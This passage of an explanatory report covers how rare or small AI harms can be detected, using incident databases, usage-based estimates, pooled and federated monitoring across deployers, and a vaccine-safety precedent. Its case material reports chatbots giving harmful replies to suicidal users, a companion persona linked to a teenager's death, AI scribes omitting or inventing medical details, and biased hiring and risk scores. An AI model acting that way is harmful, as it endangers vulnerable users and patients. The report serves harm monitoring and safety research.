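Knowing each patient does not reveal a small effect, because even doctors who remember every missed cancer cannot tell which ones the tool caused. They might also blame the tool for a run of bad luck. Knowing people also helps little when the harm happens out of sight, as when a refused loan applicant goes elsewhere, or when a tool repeats an error so regularly that staff come to see it as normal.

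### What to use when there are too few cases

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a gap as unresolved when it is too uncertain to certify, and looking at other evidence: how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how a protected characteristic could affect the outcome, and what the organisation is known to do in practice. Such evidence can justify a change even if the organisation never collects enough cases for a statistically significant result.

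Staff at the University of California, San Francisco's health system could see from a scheduling tool's inputs and its use of predictions that it might give some groups worse care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. The tool used information such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss their appointments, then double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. Instead of double-booking, the health system offered likely absentees flexible times, video appointments and help with transport or childcare.

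Asking what a model predicts also helps. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used health-risk tool that gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. The tool used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, and hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients. A clinic with only ten Black patients could have spotted this risk by asking the vendor what the score measured, although measuring the size of the effect required many more patients.

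Inspection can fail too. None of the models in Roy and colleagues' simulation received race, insurance status or any other audited characteristic as an input. Their error rates still differed by an average of 51 percentage points between insurance groups, because other inputs carried much of the same information. The researchers also built an automated check for whether a misleading input was causing a disparity. It was correct in all 144 controlled cases when they had it check the right inputs, but with the wrong inputs it missed all 48 disparities that the model had caused and gave no warning.

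Reviewing individual cases can uncover a mechanism that nobody thought to look for. The reviewer has to know that an AI tool was involved, so Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep a searchable list of their clinical AI tools and add an AI flag to incident forms. Some health systems already have a specialist review every safety report that may involve AI. In the scribe example, the reviewer could compare the recording of the consultation with the summary to see whether the scribe left out the blood thinner or the doctor never mentioned it. If the scribe left it out, that one case may be enough to get the scribe fixed, though it can't show how often the error happens.

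A site can also act on weaker evidence than the usual 5 per cent threshold requires. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* notes that a looser threshold protects smaller groups but leads to more responses to chance variation. If checking a suspicion takes an hour and ignoring it could hurt someone, a small clinic can accept several false alarms for each real fault. Copying another organisation's alarm settings is risky, though, because in Roy and colleagues' simulation, settings tuned on one set of patients did not work reliably on another.

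Some organisations can use test cases when they have too few real ones. The hospital that receives two Tigrinya calls a year would wait ten years for 20, but it could ask several Tigrinya speakers to make 20 test calls between them in an afternoon. If it investigates whenever three or more fail, it has a 91 per cent chance of catching a failure rate of one in four. If Tigrinya calls fail only 3 per cent of the time, as other calls do, the chance of a false alarm is 2 per cent. The callers should differ in age, accent and reason for calling, since 20 calls from one person might all fail for the same reason. The test would show whether the software understands Tigrinya, but not whether patients who failed to get through went without treatment.

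## What public incident records capture and omit

A clinic that catches its AI scribe leaving out a blood thinner might want to know whether this has happened elsewhere. It could search public records of AI harm, but most of their cases come from the news. The two best-known records are the AI Incident Database, which relies on people sending in reports, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

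### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by 2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors read about an AI failure and submit the article, although some set up keyword alerts or look for stories in other languages.

Editors then decide what counts as an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, actual harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

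That question works well when a chatbot urges someone to hurt themselves, but it excludes harms that a tool makes only slightly more common. In the scan example, any one of the 55 missed cancers would probably have been missed without the tool too. Unless the file contains other evidence that the tool was responsible, all 55 cases fail the test, including the five that the tool caused.

A study that measured the rise would not count as an incident either. Under the guide, studies that report a pattern without individual cases are "issues", a separate category for hazards and concerns. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called the database's definition of an incident "eventy" because a risk must materialise in an event to qualify.

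The OECD monitor is automated, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have caused harm) and unrelated stories, and keep between 10 and 30.

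The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A death, the resulting lawsuit and the settlement could therefore become three entries. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The monitor's larger total partly reflects duplicates and stories about general trends.

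### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect it, attribute it to AI and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who reports it, a database has to capture the report, and the case has to fit the database's scope.

The table follows 10,000 injuries caused by robotaxis and 10,000 medicines left out by AI scribes. The pass rates are invented, and each applies only to the cases that passed the filter before it.

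| Filter | Robotaxi injuries: pass rate | Cases left | Scribe omissions: pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 9,500 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Attribution | 95% | 9,025 | 20% | 600 |
| Recording | 95% | 8,574 | 50% | 300 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 7,716 | 5% | 15 |
| Capture | 80% | 6,173 | 30% | 4.5 |
| Scope | 95% | 5,864 | 90% | 4 |

The database records 59 per cent of the robotaxi injuries and about 1 in 2,500 of the scribe omissions. Someone comparing the entries would think robotaxi injuries were more than 1,400 times as common, although both harms occurred equally often. Doubling the pass rate at any stage doubles the final count, so if newspapers became twice as likely to run stories about scribes, the four entries would become eight without any change in the software.

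No one has measured what share of AI harms reaches public incident records, but Mengesha and colleagues judge which kinds are likely to. They give the best chance to sudden, dramatic events that clearly involve AI and happen to vocal, English-speaking people with resources, such as a fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach a court have a moderate chance. Harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is among the least likely to be recorded. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

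A rare harm can still be recorded if its outcome is shocking. Harms to small groups tend to go undisclosed or unrecorded, while harms with small effects tend not to be attributed to AI. Atherton and McGregor expect similar biases, including too many cases from wealthy countries and prominent companies.

The database does sometimes include harms that are hard to notice. In September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the case of an Australian patient whom an AI scribe had falsely recorded as taking illegal drugs. She knew that software was involved because the clinic had asked for her consent, and a national broadcaster told her story. Many patients would not have known about the software or received news coverage.

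### Chatbots and self-harm, counted several ways

Mengesha and colleagues' worked example on self-harm compares US conversations in 2024 with those in 2025.

A language model first searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests that had drawn out bad answers, and three were broader stories, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association.

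The model also estimated that the entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the broader stories produced nearly all of the increase. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which doesn't show how many received bad answers.

A search of the OECD monitor found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one was left for 2024 and three for 2025. The OECD had changed its method in November 2024 and was still reclassifying older cases, so the two years may not be comparable.

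The researchers then estimated the number of conversations from usage data:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18 per cent of them in the US. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of these users had a relevant conversation each week, the rate OpenAI had published for ChatGPT. That gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
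3. They assumed that the chatbot's response was undesired in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. That gave about 2.4 million conversations with an undesired response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| What the researchers counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
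| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Exposure tripled while harm rose 1.7-fold, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper misprints the ratio as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is nearly right.) On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of harmful conversations grew, a pattern the paper calls "mitigating".

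### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate's most important assumption is that one company's rates apply to every chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80 to around 60 per cent over the two years, so the estimate increasingly depended on services without comparable data. These include companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and built to be engaging and agreeable. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, but the estimate does not account for users' ages.

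It also applies a rate from October 2025 to every month since January 2024, and assumes that everyone used ChatGPT's default model. It counts someone who has several relevant conversations in a week only once, but counts a conversation that lasts for weeks several times.

The shares of undesired responses are an even weaker input because they come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, not from ordinary traffic. The true totals could therefore be far below 2.4 and 4 million. The trend in harm per exposure depends on the same tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share, so dividing harm by exposure largely cancels out the number of users and leaves OpenAI's test results, averaged over the months of each year.

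Comparing whole years also hides a sharp fall in the second half of 2025. Under the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 undesired responses a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. The annual total rose, but the weekly number was slightly lower in December 2025 than in January 2024, even though there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

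To reflect uncertainty, they allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. In repeated random draws from those ranges, "mitigating" received a weight of 58.6 per cent and "escalating", in which harm per exposure rises, 9.8 per cent, while the remaining 31.6 per cent was unclassifiable. The factors are rough guesses, so the decimal place means little. I would not be much more confident about the direction of the trend than those weights suggest.

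### Why a rising count does not mean a more dangerous system

Even a rough estimate of exposure is useful, because the number of entries in a database is a product of three things:

entries = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Matching entries in the AI Incident Database grew sixfold from 2024 to 2025. If the usage estimates are right, exposure tripled and harm per exposure fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, which together would account for only a 1.7-fold increase. A harmful conversation would then have been 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry in 2025 as in 2024, or 1.8 times as likely if only individual cases are counted.

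But the first year had only two entries, so chance could account for much of the change. The researchers' own search tool is supposed to report no trend when either year has fewer than three matches.

The database as a whole grew from more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues reviewed it in 2024 to 1,597 by July 2026, but that growth alone does not show whether AI systems became more harmful.

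Driverless cars are a better-documented comparison. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant ones in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property without injuring anyone. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation from industry totals and announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, but the crash count does not depend on which crashes made the news. The method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 per cent.

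### Slow harms to children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, so the collection shares most of that monitor's biases. A third of the incidents (447) involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation, often through fake nude images. Compulsive use accounted for 79. The researchers found no case of desensitisation, although their coding scheme had a category for it.

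Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a ranking of what harms children most. Growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term trouble regulating emotions develop in private and rarely produce an event anyone could report. All 1,331 accounts come from journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies, and none comes directly from a child.

One of the incidents concerns a 14-year-old boy who talked to a Character.AI persona for months before he died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues note that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. The case became public because it ended in a death and a newspaper investigated. A child who only withdrew from friends and slept badly over those months would probably not appear in any of these databases.

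### What companies tell investors

Companies' own filings might fill some of the gaps, since US-listed companies have to tell investors about important setbacks. To check this, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the companies' main securities filings from the 12 months after each incident.

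Only four of the 307 incidents appeared in a filing with enough detail to identify them. For three more, the filing mentioned a related legal consequence. For another 278, the filing contained general language about AI risks, but that language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 cases. The researchers checked for missed disclosures by reading every relevant filing for 40 incidents in full, and found none.

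The incidents disclosed in the filings mostly involved large losses or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car unit. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared in the filings. More severe harms may be more likely to be disclosed, but seven disclosures are too few to tell.

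These gaps do not show that companies broke the law. Securities rules cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a wrong answer that injures one person rarely affects the finances of a company as large as Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents. The study also started from incidents that were already public, so it cannot show whether filings reveal harms that the press missed. The clinics, schools and councils most likely to overlook a fault generally do not submit securities filings.

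### What a biased record is still good for

The AI Incident Database justifies its work by pointing to aviation, which became safe partly because investigators recorded and studied past accidents. Without a shared record of failures, companies repeat each other's mistakes. For preventing such repeats, a good description of one event can be more useful than a representative sample.

At a school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues consider the software's error ordinary. It became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. The detector's false-alarm rate would not have revealed that missing step, but this one case does. Any other school with a similar system can check its own procedure the day it learns of the case.

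The Australian patient's false drug record could help the clinic with the faulty scribe in the same way. It shows that a scribe can add false information as well as leave things out, so staff would know to check for both.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a second defence, arguing that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods using the same method. If a database records 1 in 2,500 scribe omissions every year, its entries should double when omissions double, even though it misses nearly all of them. This is a fair reason to trust trends in incident records more than totals.

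Trends in recorded incidents don't track trends in harm when the share of harms that get recorded changes. The first lawsuit over a suicide linked to a chatbot may lead reporters to look for similar cases and prompt families to read old chat logs. A database may change its method, as the OECD's did in late 2024. Or the harm may move, for example from American hospitals to countries whose newspapers the database seldom covers.

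The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how attention shifts between themes such as privacy, health and child safety. A theme's share of coverage can fall because another theme is getting more coverage, even if the harm is growing.

Even if a database's bias is stable, small counts make real changes hard to detect. If scribe omissions rose from 10,000 to 20,000 a year, the database in the invented example would go from four entries to eight, but chance alone produces a gap that large more than a third of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling, the database would need about 24 entries in the first year, which would take roughly 58,000 omissions.

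## Combining counts from many deployers

Public records of AI harm seldom include exposure, but deployers often know it. A hospital can count the summaries its AI scribe has written and, if staff log their corrections, the ones that were wrong. Pooling means combining such figures from several deployers to analyse them together.

### Fifty deployers and one fault

Suppose 50 deployers each use the same AI tool 2,000 times a month. A bad outcome normally follows 1 use in 1,000, so each deployer averages two a month. Then an update doubles the rate, raising each deployer's average to four.

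A site that knows its baseline rate can test for a rise every month. Chance alone produces five or more bad outcomes in 5.3 per cent of normal months, just above the usual 5 per cent limit, so the site has to set its threshold at six. It then raises a false alarm in 1.7 per cent of normal months and detects the fault in 21 per cent of the months when it is present.

The 50 sites together average 100 bad outcomes in a normal month and 200 in a month when they all have the fault. If the pooled test raises an alarm at 118 or more, it will give a false alarm in 4.3 per cent of normal months. When all the sites have the fault, the total will fall below 118 less than once in a billion months.

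If only one site has the fault, perhaps because of its own settings, the expected total rises from 100 to 102. The pooled test then raises an alarm in 6.5 per cent of months, hardly more often than when nothing is wrong.

| Situation | Pooled test raises an alarm | One affected site's own test raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No fault anywhere | 4.3% | 1.7% (any one site) |
| Rate doubles at all 50 sites | almost 100% | 21% |
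| Rate doubles at one site | 6.5% | 21% |
| Rate rises tenfold at one site | 51% | almost 100% |

The pooled test has 80 per cent power in a given month only if at least 14 of the 50 sites have the doubled rate. If a fault at one site raised bad outcomes to ten times their usual number, people there would notice at once, but the pooled test would miss the rise about half the time.

Testing all 50 sites separately produces at least one false alarm in 57 per cent of normal months. A Bonferroni correction for 50 tests reduces false alarms by raising each site's threshold to a count of nine, but a site with the doubled rate then reaches that threshold in only 2 per cent of months.

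A site can also pool its own data over time. It would average 24 bad outcomes a year normally and 48 with the fault. Even with a correction for testing 50 sites, a yearly test would detect the doubling 86 per cent of the time, but by then the fault would have caused about 24 extra bad outcomes at that site.

Pooling counts reveals faults that many deployers share but can hide a fault that only one has. A monitoring team that receives separate counts from each site can run a pooled test every month and slower tests of individual sites.

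### A pooled figure that hid local problems

This has happened with a hiring tool from pymetrics, a company whose models scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used the tool. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a hiring process may deserve investigation if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant.

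Across all employers, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When the researchers tested each position separately and corrected for the number of tests, 10.6 per cent of positions failed the rule for Black applicants. Black applicants sent about 40,000 applications to those positions, a quarter of all the applications they submitted.

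Failing the rule does not prove illegal discrimination, and the researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants suited the jobs. They also excluded the smallest positions, those with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They point out that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to call for merging data from different employers, which could hide the same problem elsewhere.

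Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared pooled and separate monitoring by simulating four hospitals with about 300 patients from four data sources. They added artificial shifts to the predictions of a cancer model. A central monitor that used only the combined predictions detected 55 per cent of the shifted batches, while separate monitors, each with a reference set from its own hospital, detected 86 per cent. The separate monitors also raised more false alarms, on 14 per cent of normal batches compared with 7 per cent for the central monitor. A shift in predictions need not harm anyone, since it may only mean that a hospital's patients have changed.

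### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between a single total and 50 separate estimates. Statisticians do it with hierarchical models, which assume that each site has its own true rate and that these rates vary around a common average. The model estimates the average and the spread from all the sites, then uses both to adjust each site's estimate.

Suppose the true rates average 1 per 1,000 and typically differ from that by about 0.35 per 1,000. In a standard version of the model, the adjustment works as if each site had another 8,000 uses on record, with eight bad outcomes:

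estimated rate = (8 + bad outcomes) / (8,000 + uses)

A site with six bad outcomes in 2,000 uses has a raw rate of 3 per 1,000, but the formula gives 14/10,000, or 1.4 per 1,000. A site with no bad outcomes gets an estimate of 0.8 per 1,000 instead of zero. These adjustments make most sites' estimates more accurate, because an extreme monthly count is usually due to luck. The typical error falls from 0.71 to 0.32 per 1,000.

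Combining counts makes a site that really is unusual look closer to average than it is. If a site's true rate is 2 per 1,000 and it has four bad outcomes in an average month, a month with four would give it an estimate of only 1.2 per 1,000. After a year at that rate, the estimate would still be only 1.75. A clinic that sees an estimate of 1.2 next to an average of 1 may well decide there is nothing to investigate.

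The more alike the sites seem, the more strongly the model pulls each estimate towards the average. But the spread in the sites' underlying rates is hard to measure. In this example, it raises the variance of the monthly counts from 2 to 2.5, too small a difference to detect reliably with one month of data from 50 sites. Modellers can weaken the pull on unusual sites by using a distribution that allows for a few extreme rates.

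Rafael-Palou and colleagues also tried a simpler compromise. Each hospital's monitor started with a reference set from all four hospitals and gradually gave more weight to local data. This method caught 82 per cent of shifted batches but raised false alarms on 21 per cent of normal ones. It could still be useful for a new site that has no reference data.

### Whether deployers share faults

Pooling worked so well in the first example because all 50 deployers had the same fault. Deployers that run the same version of a model with the same settings should have the same faults, although a fault may do more damage where the cases it affects are common.

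In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used, so an applicant rejected by one of those employers would also be rejected by another using the same model. Most people who applied more than once were screened by different models from the same company. Even so, 4 per cent of those who applied for ten positions were rejected from all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, which probably used a mixture of screening methods. The rejections in that experiment were consistent with independent decisions.

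The comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a vendor. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against the same person many times. A rejection is also not necessarily a mistake.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial systems on each of three tasks with known correct answers, using 11 datasets in total. On one dataset of spoken commands, the systems were wrong 22, 26 and 47 per cent of the time. All three failed on 12.9 per cent of the recordings, compared with the 2.7 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. The difference may simply reflect that some recordings were harder, and the researchers chose not to adjust for difficulty.

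Language models make similar mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

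These results affect the choice of comparison group. If an analyst compares hospitals that use one company's model with hospitals that use a rival's, and both models make the same mistake, the two groups will have similar rates of harm and the comparison won't reveal the fault. Hospitals that use no AI for the task would be a better comparison group, provided their patients are similar.

Products built on the same model may still fail in different ways. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how they adapted it. Analysts should therefore check whether two AI scribes have similar error rates before combining their counts, even if both run on the same model.

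### Combining test results without sharing counts

Hospitals may be unwilling to share even their monthly totals, because these can reveal their market share or make them look worse than their neighbours. In *Federated epidemic surveillance*, Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2025) used COVID-19 data to test a way of detecting surges without sharing counts. Each hospital tests its own counts for a surge, defined as a rise of more than 30 per cent over a recent baseline. It shares only the p-value, which is the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if there is no surge.

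A central office then combines the p-values, p₁ to p_N, from N hospitals. Fisher's method adds their logarithms:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If there is no surge and the tests are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom, so an unusually large X indicates a surge. Stouffer's method first converts each p-value to a position on the standard bell curve, written Φ⁻¹(p):

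Z = [Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) + … + Φ⁻¹(p_N)] / √N

Without a surge, Z follows the standard bell curve, and a strongly negative Z indicates a surge.

Suppose five hospitals each report a p-value of 0.15, so none has significant evidence alone. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.041 and Stouffer's gives 0.010. If one hospital instead reports 0.001 and the other four report 0.5, Fisher's gives 0.036 and Stouffer's gives 0.083. Stouffer's method is better at detecting weak evidence at every site, while Fisher's is better at detecting strong evidence at one site.

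Lyu and colleagues compared both methods with a centralised test that used the full counts. They measured how many of the centralised test's alerts each method reproduced when 90 per cent of that method's alerts were correct.

| Data | Better method | Without weights | Weighted by site size | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hospital patient counts | Stouffer's | 95% | 99% | 62% |
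| Daily insurance claims by county | Fisher's | 76% | 94% | 62% |

The centralised test would score 100 per cent by definition, because its alerts served as the correct answers. The results show that the methods lose little by keeping the counts private, but not how many of the alerts were real surges. Weighting requires sites to reveal their approximate share of cases, but for the insurance data, weights updated only every 12 weeks still improved the results.

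Counts of rare harms at small deployers are harder to combine, because many sites have no cases. In the 50-deployer example, Fisher's method would still detect the shared doubling in more than 99.9 per cent of months, but the basic form of Stouffer's method would often fail. A site with no bad outcomes has a p-value of 1, for which Φ⁻¹ is infinite, and at least one site has no bad outcomes in 60 per cent of months with the fault. Lyu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by leaving out hospitals with zero or missing counts in more than 10 per cent of their records. Applying the same rule to AI monitoring would exclude many small clinics.

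### Federated monitoring in hospitals

In federated monitoring, each site analyses its own data and shares only the results. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in Britain. They ran 898 old chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other through two commercial AI tools to simulate live use. The system monitored the images, the tools' findings and how often human readers agreed with those findings. Results appeared on a central dashboard after an average of 20 seconds.

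At the first site, the system flagged 78 unusual images, most of which had real quality problems such as poor positioning. It also signalled changes in how often the tools reported four findings. The researchers tested many findings without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these signals may be due to chance.

At the second site, the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. The researchers therefore could not analyse that site's images or AI findings, or compare these signals between the trusts.

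Data on the readers remained available from both sites. Readers' agreement with the AI stayed level at the first site but rose at the second, from about 70 per cent to about 83 per cent over ten sessions according to the fitted model. In Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, the chief executive of Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, writes that one site showed higher "automation bias", or uncritical acceptance of AI results. The study, which he co-authored, reaches a more cautious conclusion. Without correct diagnoses to check against, the researchers could not tell whether readers had become careless or had learned when to trust the tools.

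FAMOS shows that two hospital trusts can run the same monitoring software without moving patient images. The researchers did not plant a fault to see whether the system would find it, and they did not combine evidence from the two sites in a single test. It is therefore still unproven that this kind of monitoring finds harmful faults sooner than a hospital would alone, or that staff would act on its alarms.

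The American College of Radiology's (ACR) Assess-AI registry comes closer to pooling. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit their AI results with de-identified radiology reports, and a language model extracts the radiologist's findings from each report. The registry then measures how often the AI and the radiologist agree at each hospital and compares that rate with the national rate and the rate at similar hospitals. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining.

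Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If a radiologist sees the AI's result before writing the report and repeats its mistake, the registry will record agreement. The registry could therefore miss the errors that most need a second check.

### What deployers need to record

Pooling makes errors in the baseline matter more. If the true baseline in the 50-deployer example is 1.2 per 1,000 instead of 1, a single site's false-alarm rate rises only from 1.7 to 3.6 per cent, but the pooled test's rises from 4.3 to 58 per cent. Deployers therefore need a common definition of a bad outcome. If some clinics start counting wrong doses that a nurse caught in time while others count only those that reached a patient, the total could rise without any change in the tool.

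Deployers also need to count exposure in the same way. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard record called MedLog, which a hospital creates each time it uses a medical AI model. In one trial, a language model helped to report on sepsis care, and each patient's case typically produced 63 records because the system sent the model many questions. If one hospital counted patients and another counted records, their rates could differ 63-fold even if the care was identical.

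MedLog records include the model and its version, and pooling can fail without that information. Suppose only five of the 50 deployers have installed an update that doubles the rate of bad outcomes. A test of all 50 detects the fault in 23 per cent of months, while a test of those five together detects it in 84 per cent. Deployers also need to use the same name for the same version. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* notes that pymetrics may have listed the same model under different identifiers, which would make model sharing look rarer than it was.

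Analysts also need enough detail to divide the data in other ways. In a MedLog trial in New York, a model predicted that patients would miss 31.7 per cent of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5 per cent. Evening appointments made up only 0.07 per cent of the records, so the error would hardly have affected an overall average.

Duplicate cases can cause false alarms too. A patient harmed at one hospital may transfer to another, and both may report the case. If a fifth of cases appear twice but the baseline contains no duplicates, the pooled test raises an alarm in about 58 per cent of normal months. MedLog gives each event a stable identifier, which helps if the second hospital receives it. Otherwise, someone has to match patients across hospitals without revealing who they are.

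Noori and colleagues suggest keeping the data at each site or using encryption that allows calculations on data nobody can read. These methods protect privacy but make it harder to investigate an alarm, because the analyst cannot open the cases behind it and each hospital would have to review its own.

Taking part also requires money and staff time. ACR charges its smallest participants $1,500, plus a one-time registration fee of $500 for organisations new to its registries. A small radiology practice may be able to afford this, but someone there still has to connect the software and check the data before sending them.

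Deleting data quickly protects patients but can prevent a site from finding its own faults. If a site kept nothing for more than 30 days, the limit for raw data in FAMOS, the yearly test in the 50-deployer example would be impossible. Monthly totals of uses and bad outcomes for each model version would be enough for that test, so the site could keep only those and delete the patient records.

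## Finding rare harms from reports alone

Regulators often learn of a harm only through reports, without knowing how many people used the product. Drug safety offices have long worked with such reports, because drug trials are too small to reveal rare reactions. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74 per cent chance of producing no cases. Even if a case appears, doctors may not be able to tell whether the drug caused it.

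### A vaccine and a rare bowel obstruction

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999 by CDC, the US public health agency, reports that five of 10,054 vaccinated infants in trials before licensing developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another. One of 4,633 infants in the comparison group also developed it. If the vaccine had no effect, there would still be a 39 per cent chance of at least five of the six cases falling in the larger, vaccinated group.

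After RotaShield was licensed, doctors, parents and the manufacturer could report problems to a national system called VAERS. By 7 July 1999 it had received 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by 1 June, and CDC expected 14 to 16 cases within a week of a dose by chance. The reports included only 11 cases within a week of a dose among infants vaccinated before that date, so the count alone did not suggest harm.

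But doctors report only some of the cases they see. If they had reported half, the 11 reports would represent 22 cases. The timing was also suspicious. Of the 15 infants, counting one vaccinated later, 12 fell ill three to seven days after a dose, and 13 fell ill after their first dose. Unrelated cases would have been more spread out, although doctors may be quicker to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination.

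CDC then turned to data that recorded which infants had been vaccinated. At the health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente in northern California, 9,802 infants had received the vaccine. Their risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that of unvaccinated infants, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Early data from Minnesota also suggested a raised risk. None of this was conclusive, but the three sources agreed, and the next rotavirus season was months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. On 16 July, CDC recommended postponing vaccination, and the manufacturer recalled the vaccine in October.

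CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes the larger studies that settled whether the vaccine caused intussusception. One covered 463,277 children, 56,253 of them vaccinated. Vaccinated infants were 30 times as likely as others to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated.

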